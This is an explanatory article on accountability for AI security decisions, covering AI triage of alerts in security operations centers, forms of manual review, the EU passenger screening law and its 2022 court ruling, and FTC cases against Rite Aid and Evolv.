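# Accountability for AI Security Decisions and the Practice of Manual Review

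## What an AI security decision is and what accountability for it requires

Companies, hospitals and public agencies defend their computer networks with software that issues an alert when it detects a possible sign of attack, such as an odd login or an unfamiliar program. A team called the security operations center (SOC) handles these alerts. Its analysts once made nearly all the decisions themselves, but software now makes many of them, increasingly through AI models. These models can dismiss an alert as harmless, lock an employee's account or cut a machine off from the network before anyone on the team has looked at the alert.

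An AI security decision is a judgment by an AI model that determines, or helps determine, how an organization treats a possible attack. A wrong judgment can leave an intruder inside the network or lock out an innocent person, and someone has to answer for it. Laws, standards and company policies often rely on manual review as a safeguard, in which a person examines the automated decision and has the power to change it.

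### The path of one alert

In an invented case, an intruder one night tries a few common passwords against every account at a company and gets into a finance employee's account. The login leaves a line in a log.

Software first decides whether that line becomes an alert. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from across the organization and runs detection rules over them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organizations to rely on technical tools for this because there are too many events for people to read. If no rule matches the login, no alert is created. A second program may then remove alerts that are very probably harmless before they take up an analyst's time, a stage that *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and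 Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering.

If the alert survives both, it goes to triage, where the SOC's first line of analysts, or an AI model in their place, either closes it or escalates it to more senior analysts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. An attack dismissed at this stage can therefore continue undetected. Many alerts should still be closed. Often a rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that particular organization (the finance employee may just have been working late), and only a check of the local context can show this.

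That check is the investigation. An analyst looks up where the account usually logs in from, which device it used this time and what happened in the mailbox afterwards. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026)

 tests a workflow in which large language models do part of this work: they choose and run the log queries, then interpret the results. Software that works this way also influences when the search stops. If the evidence meets the organization's criteria, the SOC declares an incident and ranks it against the others by risk, and a scoring model may supply the ranking.

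The last step is containment, which here means locking the account or isolating the laptop. NIST suggests that organizations consider letting their tools do some of this automatically. It recommends more firmly that human staff be able to choose containment steps by hand, instead of or in addition to the automated ones. By this point, software may have decided whether the login became an alert, whether the alert reached the queue and stayed open, what evidence counted, how urgent it was, and what to do about it, though the employee would notice only the last of these decisions.

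### Recommendation, verdict and action

A model's output matters more if it takes effect without anyone reading it. A recommendation changes nothing until a person acts on it. For example, Microsoft Defender for Office 365, an email security product, investigates alerts and proposes remedies, which wait for security staff to approve or reject them.

A verdict is a conclusion about an alert, and a verdict of "benign" usually closes the alert. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent that works through alerts without step-by-step human input. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies an alert as malicious. It attaches an explanation to each classification, and analysts can change the classification.

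An action changes something for a system or a person. For example, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption disables user accounts and contains devices during an attack. Microsoft states a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, where confidence means precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real. Taken at face value, that allows up to one wrong hit in a hundred. The figure is Microsoft's own, and precision does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

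Product settings blur these distinctions. The email tool that waits for approval before any remedy also resolves alerts on its own when it finds no threat, so those closures skip the approval step. On devices set to Microsoft's "Semi" automation level, attack disruption can still act without manual approval, although the name suggests that a person signs off. A research prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) has a similar gap. Its triage agent decides whether to escalate or close each alert and gives reasons. A control layer logs every decision and permits only read-only actions, so the agent cannot lock the wrong account, but it can still close an alert that it should have escalated.

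### From fixed rules to agents

Early SOCs ran on rules that people wrote by hand (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*). Tools for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) came next. They run scripts, called playbooks, that attach a fixed response to a type of event, such as isolating a machine when a scanner finds malware on it. With either approach, an investigator could trace a bad decision to a particular rule and usually to whoever wrote it.

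Machine learning weakened that link, because a trained model learns its criteria from past data. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT, a system that imitates analysts' earlier decisions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Language models then added summaries and explanations, and agents built on them can choose their own next step.

Microsoft also announced a change to a default setting on its blog in January 2021. Customers who had opted into public previews would go from approving every remedy to full automation (israelcohen, 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*). Microsoft introduced its phishing triage agent in March 2025. By July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber had put on general sale an agent that contains high-confidence identity threats by itself (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*).

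### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless event or innocent person that a tool or analyst flags as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that they judge harmless or fail to flag. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless events that get flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of all real threats that are missed.

In alert filtering, Ndichu and colleagues treat a suppressed attack as far worse than a false positive, because a false positive takes some of an analyst's time while the damage from a suppressed attack has no upper limit. Designers therefore try to suppress as many alerts as they can while keeping the false negative rate within a set limit, typically under 2% in production systems. That reasoning suits verdicts better than containment, where a false positive can stop a hospital ward's computer or lock an employee out, harming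 people outside the SOC.

### Four questions of accountability

Accountability for a security decision is a matter of who must answer for it, what record of it exists, who can challenge it, and who bears the loss if it was wrong.

NIST places responsibility for cybersecurity risk with an organization's leadership. It also recommends that written policy set out every role in incident response, including those of outside contractors, and that the people in those roles have the authority to carry them out. An AI agent complicates the record of who is responsible. When Microsoft's triage agent starts on an alert, it assigns the alert to itself, using an identity the customer has set up for it. The "assigned to" field then shows the agent, but the organization still needs a person who answers for the result.

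The record, or audit trail, should show what evidence the system had, what it concluded, what it did and who approved it. NIST asks organizations to record the actions they take during an investigation and to protect the integrity of those records. Generative AI makes this more pressing. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Congress's audit office, classes such models as nondeterministic, meaning the same input may produce different outputs. Running the same alert through the model a month later may not reproduce the decision, so the organization has to save the evidence and the output when the decision is made.

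Some people can challenge an AI security decision more easily than others. Security staff can reverse any automatic containment, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how they select the locked account or device in the incident record and release it. The locked-out employee cannot do this and must find someone who can. When an alert is wrongly closed, the customers whose data an intruder is copying are in a worse position, because they do not know there was a decision to dispute.

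People who had no part in a security decision often bear the loss it causes. Releasing a locked account restores access but doesn't make up for a lost day's work. Organizations can shift some of the financial risk by contract, and NIST lists sharing the consequences with another party as one of four basic responses to risk. However, its recommendation for supplier contracts concerns security performance and the disclosure of vulnerabilities and incidents. The parties must negotiate who pays for a mistaken lockout, or a court must decide.

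### Forms of manual review

Under prior approval, a person must complete the review before the action goes ahead. In after-the-fact review, a person examines some or all decisions once they have taken effect. Sampling is a form of after-the-fact review in which reviewers check only a portion of decisions, chosen at random or by a rule. With intervention on exceptions, people step in only when the software passes them a case or something visibly goes wrong.

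Mohsin and colleagues divide SOC work into five levels of autonomy, and these forms appear at different levels. At level 2, for example, a SOAR tool prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for an analyst to confirm. At level 3, it isolates machines by itself, while analysts review its work periodically or respond when it flags uncertainty or a new attack pattern. At level 4, analysts mostly audit.

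The framework defines autonomy as A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is the analysts' trust in the system, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement is the remainder, H = 1 − A. If trust reaches 1, autonomy is complete, however risky the task is. H also does not distinguish an hour spent on approvals from an hour spent on audits, although only an approval can stop a wrong lockout before it happens.

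When people review only exceptions, the software picks the cases, so an error that the model makes with high confidence never reaches the reviewer. In any of these forms of review, the reviewer needs enough information, competence and authority to reach a different result. Lawyers discuss this condition as meaningful human involvement.

### An illustration with 10,000 alerts

This example uses invented numbers to show how review time and missed attacks relate. A SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. (Actual volumes vary; *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports more than 3,000 a day for enterprises.) An AI model flags 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the harmless alerts, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each alert.

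| Group of alerts | Alerts a day | Real attacks among them, on average | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 209 | 9.5 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 9,791 | 0.5 | about 2,450 |
| Random 5% sample of those not flagged | 490 | 0.025 | 122 |

The model looks accurate, yet about 21 of every 22 alerts it flags are harmless. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless majority produces far more false alarms than real detections. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. The example here also assumes ten times the share of real attacks found in one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to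 true attacks. At that rate, the model would flag about 201 alerts a day, and on average fewer than one would be a real attack.

A stricter threshold would shorten the queue, but *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) warns that reducing false positives risks increasing false negatives. If the SOC halves the false positive rate to 1% and the share of attacks caught falls from 95% to 90%, the time needed to review flagged alerts drops from 52 hours to about 27, but missed attacks double from one every two days to one a day.

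At the original settings, reviewing the flagged alerts takes 52 hours a day, which is the work of six or seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. They will see the false positives, because those are in the flagged queue. The missed attacks are among the other 9,791 alerts, and reading all of those would take more than 300 analysts. Reviewing a random 5% sample takes over twice as long as reviewing the whole flagged queue and has a 5% chance of including any given missed attack. Even if reviewers recognize every attack in the sample, they will find one about every 40 days, while the model misses around 20 in the same period. There is nearly a 50% chance that a full month of samples will contain no missed attacks.

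## Air passenger screening: the EU law that requires a person to check every match

European Union law requires manual review for one kind of automated security decision, the screening of air passengers. These border security rules do not apply to a company defending its network, but the work resembles alert triage. Software checks a stream of records against lists and rules and flags a small share of them, and staff decide which flags deserve action. In 2022 the EU's highest court examined how often the software is wrong and what staff must do about it.

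### How a booking becomes a match

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). It may hold the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, travel agent and baggage information, all of it unverified. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send the records for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world to a national Passenger Information Unit. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. The records arrive one to two days before departure, which gives the police time to prepare.

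The unit's software compares passengers' data with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, and with preset criteria meant to find offenders the police do not yet know. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, quotes the European Commission's description of these criteria as search criteria, drawn from investigations and intelligence, that pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the law's first two years, gives examples from national authorities, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveler would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay.

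In one case, criteria written after the arrest of several drug smugglers led to a passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. Kuskonmaz (2026) asks how such systems create the "risky" travelers they then govern. The heroin case shows part of the answer, since criteria based on earlier arrests will find people who travel like those the police have already caught.

### The two rules on review

Article 6(5) of the Directive requires staff to check every positive match individually and "by non-automated means" to verify whether the police or another competent authority needs to act. This is a form of prior approval, because Article 6(6) allows the unit to pass on a match only after the check, and only case by case.

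Under Article 7(6), the authorities that receive the match may not rely on the automated processing alone to make a decision that harms a person's legal position or otherwise significantly affects them. The EU's general data protection rules restrict automated decisions in similar terms, and its AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

Some matches are simple to review. When a passenger only shares a name with a wanted person, staff can compare the other details and discard the match. A match against preset criteria is harder to check because there is no identity to confirm or rule out. The reviewer has to judge, for example, whether an odd route is suspicious.

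### Five in six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organization, challenged Belgium's version of the law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its judgment of June 21, 2022 (C-817/19), the Court upheld the Directive, but only on a narrow reading. The Court noted in paragraph 106 that in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed the automated match to be incorrect for "at least five out of six individuals identified".

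The Court took its figure of five in six dropped matches from the European Commission's review, whose percentages only roughly support it. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and staff confirmed 0.04%, so they dropped 84% of the matches. In 2019 it flagged 0.59% and staff passed on 0.11%, so they dropped about 81%, slightly less than five in six. Out of every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 and reviewers cleared about 4,800.

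Those 4,800 are still less than half a percent of all travelers. *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, attributes the high share of wrong matches to the base-rate problem, which arises because so few passengers are offenders.

The average also hides large differences between countries. For the Austrian unit's first months in 2019, EDRi reported about 490 hits a day that needed verification and 51 confirmed matches in the whole period, well under 1%. Countries may count hits and confirmations differently. All these figures treat the reviewer's decision as correct, so they cannot show how often reviewers cleared a real suspect or confirmed a match for an innocent traveler.

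The Court of Justice concluded that the errors made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, since the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It added that, with so many false positives, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. By that reasoning, a unit that approves matches without really examining them weakens the legal case for screening anyone. EDRi's *Opinion on the Passenger Name Record CJEU case*, by contrast, calls matches against complex criteria and profiles inherently flawed. If that is right, even thorough human review would not justify using them.

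### Why the criteria may not rewrite themselves

The Directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court of Justice interpreted that term as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, and in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

The Court's second reason was that AI technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. If a reviewer knows that the software flagged someone for taking a long and expensive route, they can look for an innocent explanation, such as a stop to visit family. If the software returns only a score, the reviewer can still read the booking but does not know which feature needs explaining, or whether the model reacted to a proxy for ethnic origin. The Court thought this opacity could make the individual review redundant and deprive passengers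 of an effective way to challenge the match in court. EDRi points to the same argument in the earlier opinion of the Advocate General, the Court's legal adviser on the case.

The literal argument does not clearly exclude a model that people train, test and then freeze, because such a model does not change its own criteria. The argument from opacity still applies if nobody can explain the model's matches, so a unit that wanted to use a frozen model would have to show that its reviewers can follow the reasons for a match.

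Units can still improve their criteria, as long as people make the changes. The Court requires units to review the criteria regularly and to use their experience to reduce false positives. The criteria must also take into account circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against.

### What the reviewer must do

Article 6(5) does not define an adequate review, so the Court of Justice set out what one involves. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that practice within a unit is uniform. The unit must also set objective review criteria, so that staff can check whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the screening was discriminatory. If the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the match on.

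Reviewers must also check that the suspected offense has an objective link to air travel. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its guidance, *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), that this link needs facts and evidence, and that a police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough.

If the reviewer disagrees with the software, the judgment also requires the authorities to take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated one. The unit must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. Units and their supervisors must have the staff and equipment to do this work.

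A passenger must be able to understand how both the screening criteria and the review criteria work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to reveal the criteria at that stage. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat. Few passengers would know they had anything to challenge unless they were told about a positive match, and the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the Court also seems to require authorities to notify them.

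The Court did not require outside reviewers at the matching stage, where the unit's own staff check its software's matches. It was stricter about police requests for stored records after a flight, which a court or an independent authority must approve in advance except in urgent cases. The European Data Protection Board adds that approval by an independent officer would not be enough if the officer's authority is not itself independent.

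### The passenger nobody flags

These review duties all apply only after a positive match. In 2019 more than 99% of passengers produced no match, so no reviewer would have looked at the booking of any trafficker among them. The Court of Justice acknowledged the possibility of false negatives, but the safeguard it relied on, manual review, cannot reduce them. Review can only add to the number of suspects who get through, when a reviewer wrongly clears a suspect the software flagged.

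The European Commission's published statistics count matches and confirmations, so they show what share of matches reviewers confirmed, but not what share of offenders the screening caught.

Police can find some missed suspects later by requesting stored records, though the Court allows this only when new circumstances justify it. The Court also limited the general storage of passenger records to six months. After that, a unit may keep a passenger's record only if objective material connects that person to terrorism or serious crime. The Commission had defended a five-year period partly because some passengers are identified as a risk only late in an investigation. The shorter limit protects millions of innocent travelers but leaves less time to find missed suspects.

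Staff could check a random sample of unflagged passengers to look for misses, but this would conflict with another safeguard. Nobody further accesses the data of passengers without a match, which the Commission counts in the system's favor.

### Slow adoption by the member states

The European Commission found that by 2020, well before the judgment, every member state had put the duty to verify matches into national law. But three had not correctly adopted the related requirements on what the processing logs must contain, and four had fallen short on the ban on discriminatory criteria.

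Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, describes the Court as a bulwark that imposes strict conditions on measures against crime and terrorism. Member states have been slow to adopt the Court's stricter reading. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across member states, although some had begun to adapt.

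Limits on screening flights within the EU met early resistance. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) explains that a state may screen all such flights only if it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that, soon afterwards, the presidency of the Council, where national governments meet, cited "strong operational reasons" for continuing. A 2025 regulation on passenger data now sets criteria for selecting these flights, and the Board considers the criteria consistent with the judgment.

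A German bill would amend the passenger data law in response to the ruling. The airline association, the Bundesverband der Deutschen Luftverkehrswirtschaft, lists the bill in its parliamentary lobby register entry, *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten* (2024), and fears that the change will make data collection more complex for airlines. In *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), the federal government (Bundesregierung) answered questions from Left party members of parliament about the bill and the screening.

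According to a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the system covered about 153 million passengers in 2024, and comparison with databases produced 207,409 hits. After review, staff passed on about 90,000 and dropped the other 57% or so. This is a much smaller share than five in six, but it does not show that the software improved, because the 2024 figure leaves out matches against preset criteria.

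The referrals led to 10,426 measures against wanted people. These included 1,525 arrests, or one for every 136 hits, and 3,908 open checks, according to heise's *BKA*, a news report named after the federal police office that runs the German unit. Another 67,059 referrals came from searches for objects. The authorities did not evaluate what followed from those, so nobody can say whether the reviewer was right about roughly three-quarters of the matches that passed review.

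The screening is still expanding. Teige reports in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* that since December 1, 2026, an agreement with the EU has allowed Iceland to obtain booking records from airlines flying there from EU countries.

### What carries over to computer security

The PNR Directive binds public authorities, and the Court's reasoning is based on the fundamental rights of people under state surveillance. A company that locks an employee's account or lets an AI agent close alerts has no duties under the Directive. Its security team could still adopt several of the requirements as good practice.

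Objective review criteria are the easiest to transfer. A SOC can write down what an analyst must check before confirming that a login is malicious, so that two analysts with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. It can also record the review alongside the model's output, and make the analyst's verdict prevail when the two conflict. Following the Court's approach to secrecy, an employer could explain to a locked-out employee in general terms how the detection works, without revealing rules that an intruder could exploit, and give the full evidence to whoever hears the appeal.

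The concern about opacity applies to any model whose results a person has to check. The ban on self-learning criteria applies less readily to company security, since it depends partly on a word in the Directive that a company's security policy need not contain. A detector that never changes will also miss more attacks over time as attackers change their methods. A SOC could adopt the Court's alternative and have people approve each change to the model before it takes effect.

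The time available for review and the low number of matches are harder to reproduce in cybersecurity. Passenger units receive their data a day or more before the flight, while an intruder may be copying files during the review. Germany's 207,409 database hits come to fewer than 600 a day nationwide, far fewer than the alerts a single large company can receive.

A SOC that copied Article 6(5) exactly would review the alerts its AI model marks as malicious but not the ones the model closes. The EU has a privacy reason for not examining unflagged travelers. That reason is weaker for closed alerts, which already concern activity on the organization's own systems, so a SOC has more freedom to check a sample of them.

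## Rite Aid: a regulator acts on false security alerts

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had people look at automated matches before acting on them, but it gave them little training and kept poor records of the results. From 2012 to 2020, facial recognition cameras in hundreds of its stores searched for suspected shoplifters and alerted employees, who decided whether to confront the customer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company and announced a settlement on December 19, 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers from them. Because the parties settled, no court tested these allegations, although the FTC cited the company's own data and internal documents for many of them.

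### From watchlist to confrontation

Rite Aid and its vendors built a database of "persons of interest", mainly people the company believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, plus some the police had asked businesses to look out for. Each entry, called an enrollment, held a photo and, where known, the person's name, year of birth and alleged behavior. Most photos came from store cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid trained its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the images indefinitely.

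Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and the software compared each face with the database. It gave each comparison a confidence score, and if the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones. The alert showed the two photos side by side with an instruction, but usually not the score. Employees were supposed to follow the instruction if they believed the photos showed the same person.

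Most enrollments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. A milder instruction was to observe the person and offer customer service. The most severe was to call 911 and report that a potentially violent person had entered the store.

According to the FTC, employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of family or coworkers, and sent them away without medicine they had come to buy. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told the company she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught.

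### The alleged failures

After its pilot, Rite Aid produced an internal presentation that favored expanding the program and listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The company had not measured false positives during the pilot or asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. That vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again obtained no test results, and the new vendor's alerts warned that a match was only "probable".

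The company's standards for photos called for even lighting and a face turned to the camera, but it regularly enrolled pictures that did not meet them. One employee told a vendor that most of the images were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. An executive complained that one bad photo, enrolled with an instruction to contact the police, had set off "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded.

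Many of the errors were obvious without expertise in comparing faces. In one five-day period, the software reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another photo in May 2020, and by July it had generated over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. More than 99% of the photo's alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. Comparing the times and places of the alerts would have shown that both entries were unreliable, but Rite Aid left such entries active.

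Nobody knows what share of all alerts were wrong. Rite Aid's second system let employees record an outcome for each alert, including "Bad Match", and company policy required them to do so. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false positives, but the alerts with recorded outcomes were not a random sample, so their error rate is not a reliable estimate for the rest.

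The evidence on race and gender is also indirect. In its press release, the FTC said that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly White ones. The complaint infers this from confidence scores. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Applying the same reasoning to enrollments with typically feminine names suggests more errors for women. Rite Aid never measured error rates by group. The difference in exposure to facial recognition is better documented. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

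### Why the employees' judgment did not protect the company

Formally, this was prior approval, because the software could not remove anyone from a store and employees were free to reject a match. The thousands of "Bad Match" records show that they often did.

Employees had little to base the decision on. They couldn't see the confidence score, so a borderline match looked the same as a strong one. Rite Aid told them to call out the enrolled person's name before asking a customer to leave, but by July 2020 most enrollments lacked a first or last name. It did not require them to check identification. The training was supposed to take an hour or two, and the company rarely checked that it had happened. The materials mostly explained how to use the app and add enrollments, and the FTC alleged that no employee learned how to compare two faces. In one store, employees called the police on a Black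 woman and asked her to leave before they realized that the alert was wrong. They described the enrolled photo as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

Automation bias may have contributed to such cases, but the complaint does not measure it. The complaint does show that employees sometimes made the outcome worse than if they had followed the software's instruction. When the instruction was to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing the customer.

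An employee who correctly rejected a match helped only that customer, because the enrollment stayed in the database and another store could receive the same false alert an hour later. A SOC has the same problem when nobody repairs a faulty detection rule. The rule keeps producing false alerts even if analysts close each one correctly.

The employees' involvement was part of the legal case against Rite Aid. Employees harmed customers by searching them, accusing them and calling the police, whether or not the company had instructed them to. An alert that nobody acted on would have done a customer little harm. The FTC therefore asked whether Rite Aid had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from the whole process, including how it prepared and supervised the employees who acted on alerts.

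### Unfairness as a legal basis

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC did not have to show that Rite Aid had promised accuracy or meant to harm anyone.

The alleged facts fit the first two elements well. Customers were searched and publicly accused, and they could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had told its employees to keep secret. The FTC addresses the third element in one sentence of the complaint and doesn't estimate how much theft the cameras prevented. Rite Aid could have contested that point if it had fought the case.

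The same test could apply to a bank whose AI model wrongly locks customers out of their accounts. A lockout can stop someone from paying rent, and customers can't foresee being flagged. But the bank would have a stronger argument about benefits, because locking a hijacked account protects its owner. The test would be harder to apply to a locked-out employee, since it concerns injury to consumers.

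Rite Aid's vendors were not defendants. *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* (2024), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that companies bear significant responsibility for how they use surveillance technology, even when they buy it off the shelf. The vendor's disclaimer may have protected the vendor in a dispute with Rite Aid, but it did not reduce Rite Aid's obligations to its customers.

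The second count concerned data security. In 2010 Rite Aid had settled an earlier FTC case by agreeing to run and document a comprehensive information security program. The FTC alleged that the company had since shared personal information with more than 420 outside providers, and that it had often assessed their security by phone or in meetings without keeping proper records. Together, the two counts show that a company can face an unfairness claim for acting on false alarms and another for protecting customers' data too weakly, which leaves it little room to solve one problem by creating the other.

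### What the order requires

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores and online for five years. The company must also delete the photos and videos it collected, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same. The reasoning, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (2024), is that a business should not keep profiting from models it built with illegally obtained data.

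Other duties apply to any automated biometric security system that Rite Aid adopts later, even if it doesn't use faces. In its business guidance on the case, the FTC says that the company will need solid proof of accuracy before it switches such a system on. It must then test the system every year under conditions close to real use, according to *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. According to Morrison Foerster, the duties also include a yearly written assessment of the risks from false positives, including whether they fall more heavily on some groups, and an annual evaluation for the board or senior officers. If Rite Aid has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm, it must shut the system down.

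Customers also get a way to object. Rite Aid must notify people in writing when it adds them to a database and when it acts against them because of a match. Under the old system, a wrongly accused customer might never have learned that a camera was involved. Rite Aid must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing. It must post notices in stores and online where people can read them before the system collects their data.

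The order imposed no fine, and the customers whom employees had searched or thrown out received no money through the settlement. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had eliminated one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which concerns a later case, Ferguson (2024) explains that the decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, limits the agency to forward-looking injunctions when it sues under the provision it used against Rite Aid.

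### A settlement, not a ruling

The FTC may file a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, a much lower standard than proof. Once a judge signs an agreed order, the company must obey it, but the judge has not decided whether the conduct was unfair. Another company could dispute both the FTC's facts and its reading of the law.

In a statement carried by Chain Store Age, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. It also said that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating the company. According to the complaint, Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent, which is consistent with the company's account of the timing.

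Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wanted the settlement to have a wider effect. According to Morrison Foerster, he called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like" and said hiring and pricing software had similar problems. DLA Piper likewise advises other companies to treat the order as a guide. That is sensible advice for avoiding a lawsuit, but the order's duties bind only Rite Aid. In *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, a 2024 interview, Bedoya was careful to describe the facts as "allegations that were part of a settlement".

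### Evolv and the claims of a vendor

In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which makes and sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons on people walking through. The FTC said that over 800 schools had the scanners. It alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Higher sensitivity usually means fewer missed weapons but more false alarms, which people have to deal with. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the machines, so the staff cost more than three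 times as much per year as the equipment. The district still considers the scanners an effective deterrent.

Both counts against Evolv alleged deception, so the case was about what the company told its customers. The second count concerned a test report that Evolv promoted as fully independent. Ferguson summarizes the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings.

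A judge signed the agreed order on December 5, 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about detection, false alarms and labor costs. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Evolv may sell a scanner that misses knives as long as it does not mislead buyers about it. Buyers can at least demand evidence for any figures on how many staff the alarms will require.

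All five commissioners voted for the Evolv case, but they disagreed about the remedy. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Ferguson accepted that right but thought it was at the very edge of the agency's authority.

### Changes in FTC policy since 2025

Ferguson later became chairman, and the FTC began to reconsider earlier AI cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. That instruction is broad enough to include the Rite Aid and Evolv orders.

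The first order the FTC set aside was a 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI* reports that on December 22, 2025, the agency decided that the facts it had alleged did not violate Section 5. The case did not involve security, but the reversal shows how much an untested settlement depends on the commissioners in office.

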